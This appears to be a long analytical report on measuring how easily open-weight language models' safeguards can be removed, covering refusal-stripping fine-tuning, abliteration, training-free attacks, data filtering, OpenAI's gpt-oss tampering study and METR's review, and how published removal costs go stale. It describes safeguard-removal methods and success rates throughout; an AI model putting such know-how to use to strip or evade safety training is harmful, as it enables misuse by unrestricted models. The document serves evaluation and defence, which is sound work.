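Ideally, testers would put realistic dangerous questions to the stripped model and have experts mark the answers. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, know of no such set of questions and point out that publishing one could itself be a security risk. They measure two things separately instead. Compliance is the share of 283 harmful biology requests that the model answers, and accuracy is the share of WMDP's harmless biology questions that it gets right. Their estimate of dangerous ability is

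$$K = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

and the safety gap is K for the stripped model minus K for the released one.

The table shows their results for Llama 3 models after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. The last three columns are calculated from their figures.

| Model size | Accuracy after | Compliance before and after | K before | K after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
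| 1 billion | 57% | 2%, 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 67% | 3%, 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0%, 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82% | 18%, 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3%, 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning removed the refusals in 8 to 24 steps at every model size, so the number of steps would hardly distinguish the smallest model from the largest, even though their dangerous ability afterwards differs by a factor of two. Removing the refusals barely changed accuracy, which means that Meta's safety training had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

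Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. That is broadly right, but the 70-billion-parameter model has a narrower gap than the 8-billion-parameter model because its released version already answered 18 percent of the harmful requests. A developer could therefore narrow the gap by shipping weaker refusals. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model answered 74 percent of the requests as released and fewer after fine-tuning, which gives it a negative gap. Between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, Qwen's gap grew from 0.03 to 0.60, and more than half of that growth came from better refusals in the larger released models. K after tampering is therefore a better measure of how dangerous a model is without its refusals than the gap, which measures how much the refusals suppressed.

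Even K after tampering depends on the attack. Dombrowski and colleagues also tried abliteration, which they call refusal ablation. The 8-billion-parameter Llama complied with 98 percent of harmful requests after abliteration and 73 percent after fine-tuning on harmful examples, so its K was 0.73 rather than 0.53. Abliteration also reduced the quality of the model's answers less. A language model rated answers to harmless trivia questions at 93 percent for the original, 92 for the abliterated version and 70 for the fine-tuned version. All three had almost the same accuracy on the multiple-choice test, so a K based on multiple-choice accuracy can miss a loss of usefulness. Dombrowski and colleagues could not make a good abliterated version of the largest Llama, so its K of 0.68 may be too low.

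The accuracy figures also overstate the ability of small models. Random guessing scores 25 percent on these questions, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. A score of 57 percent may therefore reflect little knowledge of biology, and the real difference between the 1-billion- and 405-billion-parameter models is probably larger than the table shows. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. If it is less accurate on dangerous questions, K is too high.

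### An attacker with millions of dollars

Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals but didn't try to make the models better at biology. OpenAI did both to gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They assumed an attacker who could not train a comparable model from scratch but had technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars.

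The assumed seven-figure budget could be anything from $1 million to just under $10 million. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost about $6.3 million at $3 an hour. A budget in the upper part of the range would therefore cover the computing for the original training run, though not the staff, data or failed experiments. Wallace and colleagues don't report how much of the budget they used.

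Wallace and colleagues first removed the refusals with a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0 percent, and the model kept its score on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is clear evidence that refusals can be removed without damaging the model, but they don't report how many steps, GPU-hours or dollars this stage took, and neither does the model card. OpenAI writes in the main text that it clarified the costs of adversarial fine-tuning, but an appendix leaves cost estimates for follow-up.

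The study therefore doesn't report how much it costs to remove gpt-oss's refusals. Its seven-figure budget had to cover the whole attack, including the training in biology and hacking, and removing refusals alone probably costs far less. The largest Llama has more than three times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, and Dombrowski and colleagues raised its compliance from 3 to 80 percent in 20 steps. The two models had different safety training, though, so this is only a rough guide.

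### Biology

Wallace and colleagues then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist data and a web browser. They wanted to know whether it could reach the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High, so a score lower than o3's suggested that gpt-oss was below High too. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

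| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | about 20% | Above | Below | Within the noise of all three |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | 1 point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
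| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below | Significantly above all three |

The model improved most on the long-form questions, all of which the released version had refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the refusals and giving the model a browser. After extra training on laboratory procedures, the model was still worse than experts at finding errors in them.

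The comparison with experts is imprecise. Twelve scientists took TroubleshootingBench, so the 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three people. They answered 52 questions, so each is worth about 2 percentage points. Wallace and colleagues caution that some of their confidence intervals are several points wide, which makes it hard to tell whether two models really differ.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Three of the four tests had only 70, 101 and 200 questions, so a lead of 3 points could be due to chance. According to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio rated gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth in a wider assessment that included attempts by people to misuse the model.

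### Hacking

Training for cybersecurity achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 still scored higher. No model could break into any of five simulated computer networks without hints.

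The released gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't raise its score. The browser helped the model make progress in only 4 percent of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, and the model already had extensive training in the kind of skills needed to avoid them.

An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated the share of challenges that the model would solve within k attempts with the formula

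$$\text{solved}(k) = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where p is the chance of success in one attempt. If attempts were independent, α would be 1. A smaller α means that repeated attempts tend to fail together. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75 percent of the professional challenges. That may be practical for someone searching public code for weaknesses in private, but it would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

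### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach the High capability threshold in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues add that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available in open models but would not substantially advance it.

The researchers did not tamper with the rival open models, and they acknowledge that this underestimates the rivals' worst case. They used only jailbreaks to get past the rivals' refusals, and they gave the rivals no browser on the biology tests they ran themselves. This makes gpt-oss look more capable relative to the rivals, which strengthens the conclusion that its release added little. The results cannot be used to rank the four models by dangerous ability after tampering, because only gpt-oss has such a score.

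Even a well-run comparison between a new model and existing ones can miss risk that builds up gradually. If each developer goes only slightly beyond the last release, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without a clear jump. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk. They expect that even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

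Their estimate is also a lower bound, like any result from a finite set of attacks. They say a determined attacker might do better with larger training sets, more sophisticated tools or further pretraining.

### METR's review

OpenAI showed an early draft of the study to three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and published an account of its review in October 2025. The table lists the six urgent recommendations and what OpenAI did about them, according to METR.

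| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA is reliable | Fixed a version that overestimated performance and retested all models |
| Fine-tune on biology tasks more like ProtocolQA | Added training data on errors in laboratory procedures |
| Show how scores change with more computing at the time of the test | Published this for one test |
| State the attacker's assumed computing, expertise and data | Described the attacker in the paper |
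| Report refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, and separate refusals from inability | Added results for a version with only its refusals removed |
| Publish and justify clear criteria for High | Explained why it used ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |

METR counts the first five recommendations as implemented and the last as partly addressed. The recommendation about refusals matters most to anyone estimating the effects of tampering, because testing a version with its refusals removed but no extra biology training shows how much of the final score comes from willingness and how much from new ability.

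The published counts of adopted recommendations differ. METR's table lists 8 of its 17 recommendations as implemented, but METR also writes that OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated 9. The card gives only combined figures for all reviewers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. METR may have mistaken that 9 for a count of its own recommendations.

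The missing criteria are a more serious problem. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. OpenAI does name the 80th-percentile expert score on TroubleshootingBench as an indicative threshold, but it makes the final decision by weighing all the evidence. Readers therefore know that OpenAI placed gpt-oss below High, but not how close the model came to that level.

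ProtocolQA may have strongly influenced that decision. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests in use at the time. At least one reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same information.

OpenAI also rejected a proposal to test open and closed models in combination. An attacker could ask a stronger closed model most questions and use an open model with its refusals removed only for the ones the closed model refuses. The danger of the open model would then depend on how well it answers those questions, which its average score doesn't measure. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refuse its test questions, most of which are harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. That is a fair reason not to run the comparison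 with those questions, but it leaves the risk untested.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve its account. METR reports that its conclusions didn't change but that it made one material edit. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper from its discussion of the criteria for High. METR's own review was also narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI also didn't ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights, which would spare later users the cost.

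### Removing the knowledge

Removing a model's refusals is dangerous only if the model has dangerous knowledge, so a developer could instead try to keep that knowledge out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters on the same amount of text, with and without filtering. Their main filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. It removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents, including many harmless ones. In a second version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training, and those it classified as safe were restored. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

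To measure knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used two modified versions of WMDP's biology test. One has 868 multiple-choice questions and leaves out those that other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions, and the testers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so it can't compare the options. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance before any attack. Filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

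O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the filtered subjects for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which costs $27 to $100 in computing at $3 an hour. They compared the results with those of unfiltered models, one unprotected and the others protected by Representation Rerouting (which they call circuit breaking), alone or combined with Latent Adversarial Training. The filtered models were the most resistant in every test except an attack on internal activations, which raised multiple-choice scores but not scores on the harder version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this attack taught the model tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

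Earlier defences had typically failed within several hundred steps, so O'Brien and colleagues claim a more than tenfold improvement. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid Representation Rerouting but did not bring back any of the filtered knowledge. This makes sense because Representation Rerouting scrambles knowledge the model already has, whereas a filtered model has to learn it.

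The comparison has limits. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because they considered it resource-intensive and delicate, and they report the average of four fine-tuning attacks instead of the most successful one. Rosati and colleagues ran a much shorter attack on a filtered model, using test questions instead of papers, though some of the gain may have come from the model learning how to answer the questions. The models were also weak by current standards, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered one answered about half of the ordinary WMDP questions correctly.

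Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text with toxic and harmful content filtered out, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that a model needs precise facts from a small number of documents to explain how a virus spreads, but can learn rudeness or obedience from almost any text. If they are right, filtering can make a model less capable of dangerous biology but won't preserve its refusals.

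### Supplying the missing knowledge

To test whether a filtered model could use dangerous information that someone else supplied, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract, because filtering had removed the facts but not the general ability to understand a text and draw an answer from it. An attacker who has the right documents, or a search tool that can find them, therefore doesn't need to fine-tune the model.

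Adding Representation Rerouting to a filtered model helped because it disrupts the processing of dangerous text, whatever its source. With both defences, the model often failed to find the answer even when the abstract contained it. But every defence failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts.

They also argue that a model may add little in such cases, because an attacker who can find the right paper can read it too. That seems reasonable when one abstract answers the question, but less convincing when a novice has to understand and combine many technical papers, which the test questions didn't require. The gpt-oss results are a reason for caution, since the browser was one of the two main sources of improvement in biology. If a filtered model can search the web, its developer should test it with and without search.

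### Why OpenAI's filter made little difference

OpenAI had filtered the pretraining text of gpt-oss too. It reused a filter for hazardous material built for GPT-4o and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To test whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had been trained on the full amount. The two models did about equally well in biology, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect.

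OpenAI's result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, because the two teams filtered very differently. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on the subject, while OpenAI only halved a collection of biology text. A large model may learn a fact from only a few mentions, so the remaining half could be enough. OpenAI's comparison is also less controlled. Its two models differed in more than their biology text, and those other differences could have hidden an effect of filtering. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had the same design and amount of training.

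Wallace and colleagues find it reassuring that halving the biology text had so little effect, since this suggests an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it. However, they also say that restoring the documents removed by the hazard filter could make the model more dangerous, and they didn't test this.

Filtering could also work less well on larger models, because a more capable model might work out missing facts from the harmless science that a filter leaves in. Training gpt-oss-120b took more than 130 times as many GPU-hours as training one of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A direct test would compare two large models that differ only in whether their training text was filtered. For a model like gpt-oss-120b, training the second model would add about $6 million to the developer's computing bill.

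## How long a published figure stays true

Developers test a model before release, but people can attack it for years afterwards. The weights stay the same, but attack techniques, the price of computing and the supply of training data change. An estimate of the cost of removing the safeguards that was accurate on release day may therefore soon be too high.

### Why the measured cost can only fall

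Suppose testers have tried a set of attacks A₀ by release day, and other people's later attacks enlarge it to A₁. Removal cost is a minimum, so the new figure for harmfulness level h is

$$C_1(h) = \min\Big\{\, C_0(h),\ \min_{a \in A_1 \setminus A_0} c(a) \Big\}\ \le\ C_0(h)$$

where only attacks that reach h within the capability limit count. If the release document gives $300 and someone then succeeds for $30, the removal cost is $30. If the next success costs $500, it is still $30. The post-attack score is a maximum, so new attacks can only raise it. The true removal cost, C*(h), already includes the attacks that nobody has thought of, so it stays where it is while the measured cost moves towards it.

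This argument assumes constant prices and an unchanged test. The measured cost can rise if GPU rental becomes more expensive, or if testers find that a judge wrongly counted an attack as a success.

Whether a published figure stays true depends on its wording. An upper bound, such as "removing the safeguards costs at most $300", is still true after someone does it for $30, but a lower bound, such as "removing the safeguards takes at least 5,000 steps", becomes false once someone does it in 500.

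The developer can publish a repaired version of the model, but an attacker can keep the old weights. Tse and colleagues point out that such updates work only if the people building on the model adopt them.

### What brings the cost down

The cost of an attack in dollars is roughly

$$\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{operations per GPU-hour}} \times \text{price per GPU-hour} + \text{data} + \text{labour}$$

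and each part can fall separately. The unit of the published figure determines which changes show up in it.

| Cause | Training steps | GPU-hours | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better techniques | Often fall | Fall | Fall |
| Faster processors | No change | Fall | Usually fall |
| Cheaper rental | No change | No change | Fall |
| New class of attack | May fall to zero | May fall | May fall |
| More available data | May fall | May fall | Fall |

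Many better techniques come from people with no interest in removing safeguards. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), a paper from Palisade Research, attributes an eightfold cut in training time to more efficient use of the processor, an improvement that engineers had developed for language models in general.

Cheaper computing can change the post-attack score without any new attack. In the earlier staircase example, the score was 0.6 for a budget of 50 GPU-hours and 0.9 for 100. If the rental price halves, the money that used to buy 50 GPU-hours buys 100, and the score for that sum rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Readers can make this correction only if they have the whole staircase rather than a single score.

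Removing safeguards takes less work once someone shares the data for it. Volkov removed the refusals of an 8-billion-parameter model for less than $0.50 of computing, but he used private sets of about 5,000 and 18,000 questions and answers from earlier projects. Anyone without those sets would have had to find or write a substitute, which would be unnecessary if their owners published them.

Automation has reduced the work needed to remove safeguards. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of altered models on Hugging Face, reports that removing refusals required a working knowledge of a model's internals until a free program automated the job in late 2025. People published about 89 newly altered models a month in the 22 months before that, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The program accounted for only 54 percent of the new models in early 2026,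 so people were probably making more models by other means too.

### The Badllama series

Volkov writes that the GPU time needed to remove safety training fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. His appendix gives the basis for each figure.

| Year | GPU time | Model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Over 200 hours | LLaMA 65B | Scaled up from instruction training of LLaMA-7B |
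| 2023 | Tens of hours | Llama 2 13B | Private communication |
| 2024 | 5 minutes | Llama 3 8B | Volkov's own test |

The 2022 figure comes from Alpaca, a project that used 24 GPU-hours to teach LLaMA-7B to follow instructions. Volkov multiplied this by 65/7 to get an estimate of about 223 GPU-hours for the 65-billion-parameter version. Alpaca was ordinary instruction training, with no refusals to remove. Both Alpaca and LLaMA also date from 2023, not 2022.

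Volkov set out to compare models with similar scores on a test of general knowledge. Later models reach the same score with fewer parameters, so part of the fall in time comes from the models shrinking. The time fell from 223 hours to 5 minutes, a factor of about 2,700. Without the scaling to 65 billion parameters, it fell from 24 hours to 5 minutes, a factor of about 290, but those two times are still for different jobs.

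Comparing models of equal ability is useful to someone who wants any unrestricted model of a certain quality. It is much less useful for judging whether a published removal cost still holds, because that figure applies to one particular set of weights. A model with 65 billion parameters, for example, will be the same size in two years.

The 2023 figure also wasn't the minimum for its year. Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack on Llama 2, published that October, took five training steps, or a few seconds of computing by the usual rule of thumb. Volkov's attacks removed refusals more thoroughly, so the two results aren't equivalent, but the true minimum in 2023 was probably far below tens of hours.

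Volkov's comparison of methods on the same model is better evidence about the effect of technique. Newer methods cut the time needed to remove safeguards from 5 minutes to 1 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and from 45 minutes to 30 for the 70-billion-parameter one. He describes the saving as three- to fivefold, but for the larger model it is only 1.5-fold. He left a proper assessment of the answers' quality for later. The altered models mostly kept their abilities, although the smaller one's score on school mathematics fell from 76 to 68 percent after the 5-minute attack, a relative loss that would slightly exceed a 10 percent limit on that test.

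He expected costs to fall by a further factor of two to ten in 2025. Feng and colleagues' attacks in 2026 took one to two GPU-hours, much longer than 5 minutes. But the attacks ran for a fixed number of training steps instead of stopping at the first success, so their times can't be used to test the forecast.

There is good evidence that the cost of removing safeguards falls over time, but only weak evidence of how fast. For small models without special defences, the speed hardly matters any more, because a tenfold fall from 50 cents saves the attacker only 45 cents. It matters much more when a developer claims that its model's safeguards are expensive to remove.

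### Attacks that need no training

A new class of attack can quickly make a published figure obsolete. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two attacks that require no training, one of them abliteration, on models protected by TAR or by SEAM, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. They report that the attacks raised success rates from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent.

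The table shows their results for abliteration on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where they tried 96 settings of the attack on three sets of harmful requests. The second-to-last column gives the results for one setting that had done well on other requests. In the last column, a request counts as answered if any of the 96 settings worked.

| Defence | Requests | No attack | One chosen setting | Any of 96 settings |
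|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | BeaverTails | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| SEAM | AdvBench | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| SEAM | HarmBench | 1% | 8% | 93% |
| TAR | BeaverTails | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| TAR | AdvBench | 4% | 30% | 62% or 68% |
| TAR | HarmBench | 29% | 40% | 33% or 77% |

"Below 10 percent" doesn't fit the last row, which starts at 29. The paper also gives two different results for TAR in each of the last two rows, apparently for the same search. For HarmBench, 77 percent is more plausible than 33, because trying all 96 settings should do at least as well as trying one of them.

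The highest rates depend on many attempts at each request, which is realistic for an attacker who can tell a good answer from a bad one but less so for a novice who can't. Even so, a single well-chosen setting got past SEAM on most requests in two of the three sets. SEAM makes an attacker's fine-tuning damage the model, so an attack without fine-tuning never triggers it. TAR held up better, though Kuo and colleagues trained it themselves against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, whereas the original work on dangerous knowledge used 64.

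A count of training steps no longer measures how easily a safeguard can be removed once testers include an attack that needs no training, such as abliteration. Suppose a developer reports that bringing the SEAM model to 50 percent compliance on AdvBench takes 2,000 steps. With abliteration included, the figure would drop to zero, as it would for any other model on which the attack works, however different their defences against fine-tuning. The 2,000 steps would still describe resistance to fine-tuning. GPU-hours and dollars remain usable measures because running abliteration still takes some computing.

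Step counts stay accurate longer when the safeguard is filtering knowledge out of the training data. Suppressing refusals can't reveal facts that a model never learned, so an attacker still has to train the model or supply the facts in the prompt.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls resistance to harmful fine-tuning an "incomplete notion" of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources. In tests on three models, one of which had a self-destructive safeguard, these manipulations substantially increased harmful answers. The paper recommends testing at the level of prompts, activations and weights before release. Three models are too few to establish how common the weakness is, but a single successful attack that needs fewer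 resources is enough to lower the estimate of what it takes to remove that model's safeguards.

Kuo and colleagues also propose including abliteration in the defence's training, which reduces the attacks' success rates by 10 to 20 percent. Developers can do this for their next models, but it doesn't change the models they have already released.

### Defences that claim longer resistance

Even a familiar attack can defeat a defence if the attacker runs it for longer. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six defences that other researchers had designed. They applied each defence to four models of seven to eight billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model at three step sizes, making three passes over 9,000 harmful examples each time. All 72 runs made the defended model more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1.

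"More harmful than at the start" is an easy condition to meet, and results varied widely around the average. On Llama 3.1 at the largest step size, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one, but on the Zephyr model, the VAA defence kept harmfulness low throughout. In some other runs, harmfulness rose only as the model lost general ability, so those attacks might not meet the capability limit.

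Zloczower and colleagues point out that the developer has to commit to a defence before release, while the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. They borrow a check from earlier security research, doubling the length of the attack to see whether it does better. If it does, the testers stopped too early, and the published figure probably won't stay true.

A new attack has also removed most of filtering's measured advantage, though only in short runs on test questions. Fourteen months after O'Brien and colleagues published their results, Rosati and colleagues used their rescaling on one of the filtered models, this time to make it learn faster. After fine-tuning, the filtered model answered 69.3 percent of its training questions correctly, compared with 68.9 percent for an unfiltered model that they hadn't rescaled. On questions kept out of the training, the filtered model scored 54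 percent and the unfiltered one 60, but three runs of each are too few to be sure of the difference.

Researchers continue to propose defences. Three appeared in August and September 2026:

- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to stop a model from learning a forbidden subject after release. They train a disposable copy on the subject to find which internal units respond most, then adjust the original so that those units pass on almost no learning signal.
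- *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines two earlier defences, Vaccine and Booster, mainly for companies that offer fine-tuning as a service.
- *Fool's Gold* (2026) proposes deceiving people who try to remove a model's safeguards.

Li and colleagues report that, in their own tests on several families of models, gradient sealing showed stronger resistance than existing methods of suppressing knowledge. In a preliminary experiment, they completely blocked the learning signal through the tenth of units that responded most, and this reduced the attacker's gain by only 24 percent, though the finished method does more than this. They define success as withstanding every attack in a given class, which no finite set of tests can show. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) claims fundamental limits on defences that work by slowing an attacker's training. Gradient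 sealing appears to be such a defence, but whether those limits apply to it is an open question.

Vaccine and Booster were among the six defences that weakened under Zloczower and colleagues' longer attacks. Combining them might still help, but their individual results give no reason to expect that the protection would last.

None of the three new defences has a known second-party test yet, as expected so soon after publication. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement from August, still puts the best resistance found in second-party tests of methods for suppressing knowledge at several hundred steps. That estimate comes from earlier research, so the statement doesn't independently confirm it. Until outsiders have tested the new defences, a developer who uses one should report its claimed resistance as a result from the designers'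 own tests.

### Altered copies

Once someone publishes an altered version of a model, other people no longer have to remove its safeguards. If D is the cost of finding and downloading a copy that reaches harmfulness h, a later user pays

$$C_{\text{later}}(h) = \min\{\, C(h),\ D \,\}$$

which is close to zero however much the first removal cost. A high removal cost therefore protects the public only while everyone who can afford it either declines to pay or keeps the result private.

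A published figure can become outdated quickly. According to Volkov, a high-quality altered version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was publicly available within 20 days. People can also share the alteration as an add-on of less than 100 megabytes that works with any copy of the original model.

Casper and colleagues estimate that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable their safeguards. A more detailed count by 10a Labs, covering January 2024 to early March 2026, found 12,360 relevant repositories (separately published collections of files) on Hugging Face. Of these, 3,471 held newly altered models and 8,164 held copies that others had repackaged, usually compressed to run on ordinary computers. The rest held either harmful training data or mixtures of several models.

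The count is approximate. A language model classified the repositories, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. The survey also covered only one model-hosting site, so it missed copies elsewhere. Two studies from 2025 had found 8,608 and 11,000 altered models, but they used different methods, so the three numbers don't show a rate of growth.

Each altered model had 2.4 repackaged copies on average, so deleting the original does little to reduce the supply. Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies. One of them, which had published 936, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs writes that the account's models persist as copies elsewhere but doesn't say how many.

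Downloading an altered model isn't always a complete substitute for removing the safeguards yourself. One of the 2025 studies found that altered models complied with 74 percent of unsafe requests, so some still refuse fairly often. Models of three to eight billion parameters make up 41 percent of 10a Labs' collection, and users of the very largest models still need expensive hardware to run them. A published altered copy reduces the work of removing safeguards for later users, but it doesn't reduce the hardware they need to run the model.

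### Dating and retesting

A published figure stays useful if later readers can tell which changes it accounts for. They need to know when the testers last tried a new attack, which may be months before the model's release. For a dollar figure, they also need the date of the rental price.

The date alone doesn't show which known attacks the testers tried. The developer should list those attacks, give the version of the benchmark or attack software, and identify the exact model files. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly recommends fixed model versions and reproducible attack procedures for testing open-weight models. With this information, a reader who learns of a new attack can check whether the testers already tried it.

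A retest rule states when the developer will test again. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after any material change to the training data, the training methods, the model's design, its tools or the form of release. The rule also needs to cover new attacks, because they can make a removal cost outdated even when the model and its release stay the same. The evidence doesn't support a particular interval, but a fixed date for the next review would prevent a developer from overlooking a gradual decline in the removal cost.

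Retesting an unchanged model needn't be expensive. The old results remain valid because the weights are the same, so testers only have to check whether any new attack is cheaper than the current minimum. Based on the earlier estimate of $135 for 40 trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, testing a new fine-tuning attack with the same number of trials on a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $1,200 in computing. If the judge changes, testers can rescore the old answers, provided they kept them. Because the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can retest the model, even if the developer loses interest.

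Finally, the developer should say in advance what would make the figure invalid:

- If an attacker of the stated kind succeeds for less, the lower cost replaces the published one.
- If an attack succeeds without training, a figure in training steps no longer measures the ease of removal.
- If a working altered copy becomes public, the figure covers only the cost of the first removal.
- If someone finds a fault in the attack software, the judge or the ability test, the developer withdraws the figure until testers have repeated the affected work, since the correction could go either way.

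TAR's developers had to revise their claim from thousands of steps to hundreds after such a fault. If a developer misses a promised retest, readers can still treat the old removal cost as an upper bound at the prices of the time, but they shouldn't assume the safeguard is still that hard to remove.

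## Writing the entry in a release document

Most developers publish no measurement of tamper resistance, so readers can't check how old a result is or retest it. Casper and colleagues looked for tampering tests in the model cards and technical reports of ten language models. They chose the most downloaded 2025 model from each of the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads in October 2025. Six of the ten documents mention removing unsafe training data, two of them in no more than three sentences. None mentions training for tamper resistance. Only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, before release by fine-tuning it to do harm. The documents for six image and video generators often used for deepfakes don't mention tampering tests.

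Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have run tests without reporting them. They suggest that developers either don't use such methods, use them without documenting it, or lack methods that work. The last explanation is now hard to defend for tampering tests, because Hossain and colleagues have released TamperBench, free software that runs them.

### Release documents from 2026

DeepSeek's (2026) model card for V4 gives the model's size, licence, intended uses and data sources. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, and anyone may modify it under the MIT licence. The card contains no safety scores.

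Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the card for a 30-billion-parameter model released in August 2026, has much more on safety. It describes the safety training and rates the model's chemical, biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks as "moderate or lower". It lists the full-precision weights as suitable for fine-tuning, but gives no results for a model that has been fine-tuned or otherwise tampered with. It refers readers to longer reports for details of the evaluations.

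Readers could mistake other figures in the Muse Glimmer card for evidence of tamper resistance. The card reports an "attack success rate" of 28.4 percent on Siren AgentDojo. AgentDojo tests measure how often an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and they don't involve altering the model's weights. In some of its other safety tests, Meta tested the model with filters on requests and answers, which anyone who downloads the model can leave out.

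The biology scores are more relevant. Muse Glimmer answered 86.5 percent of WMDP's biology questions correctly, about the same as the 405-billion-parameter Llama in Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, although the test conditions may have differed. Because most of the questions are harmless, the score indicates what the model would still know if its refusals were removed. Meta found that Muse Glimmer's abilities roughly matched those of other models its size and fell below those of larger open models, and concluded that the release was unlikely to enable new threats. A developer with such scores already has some of the information needed for an entry on tampering.

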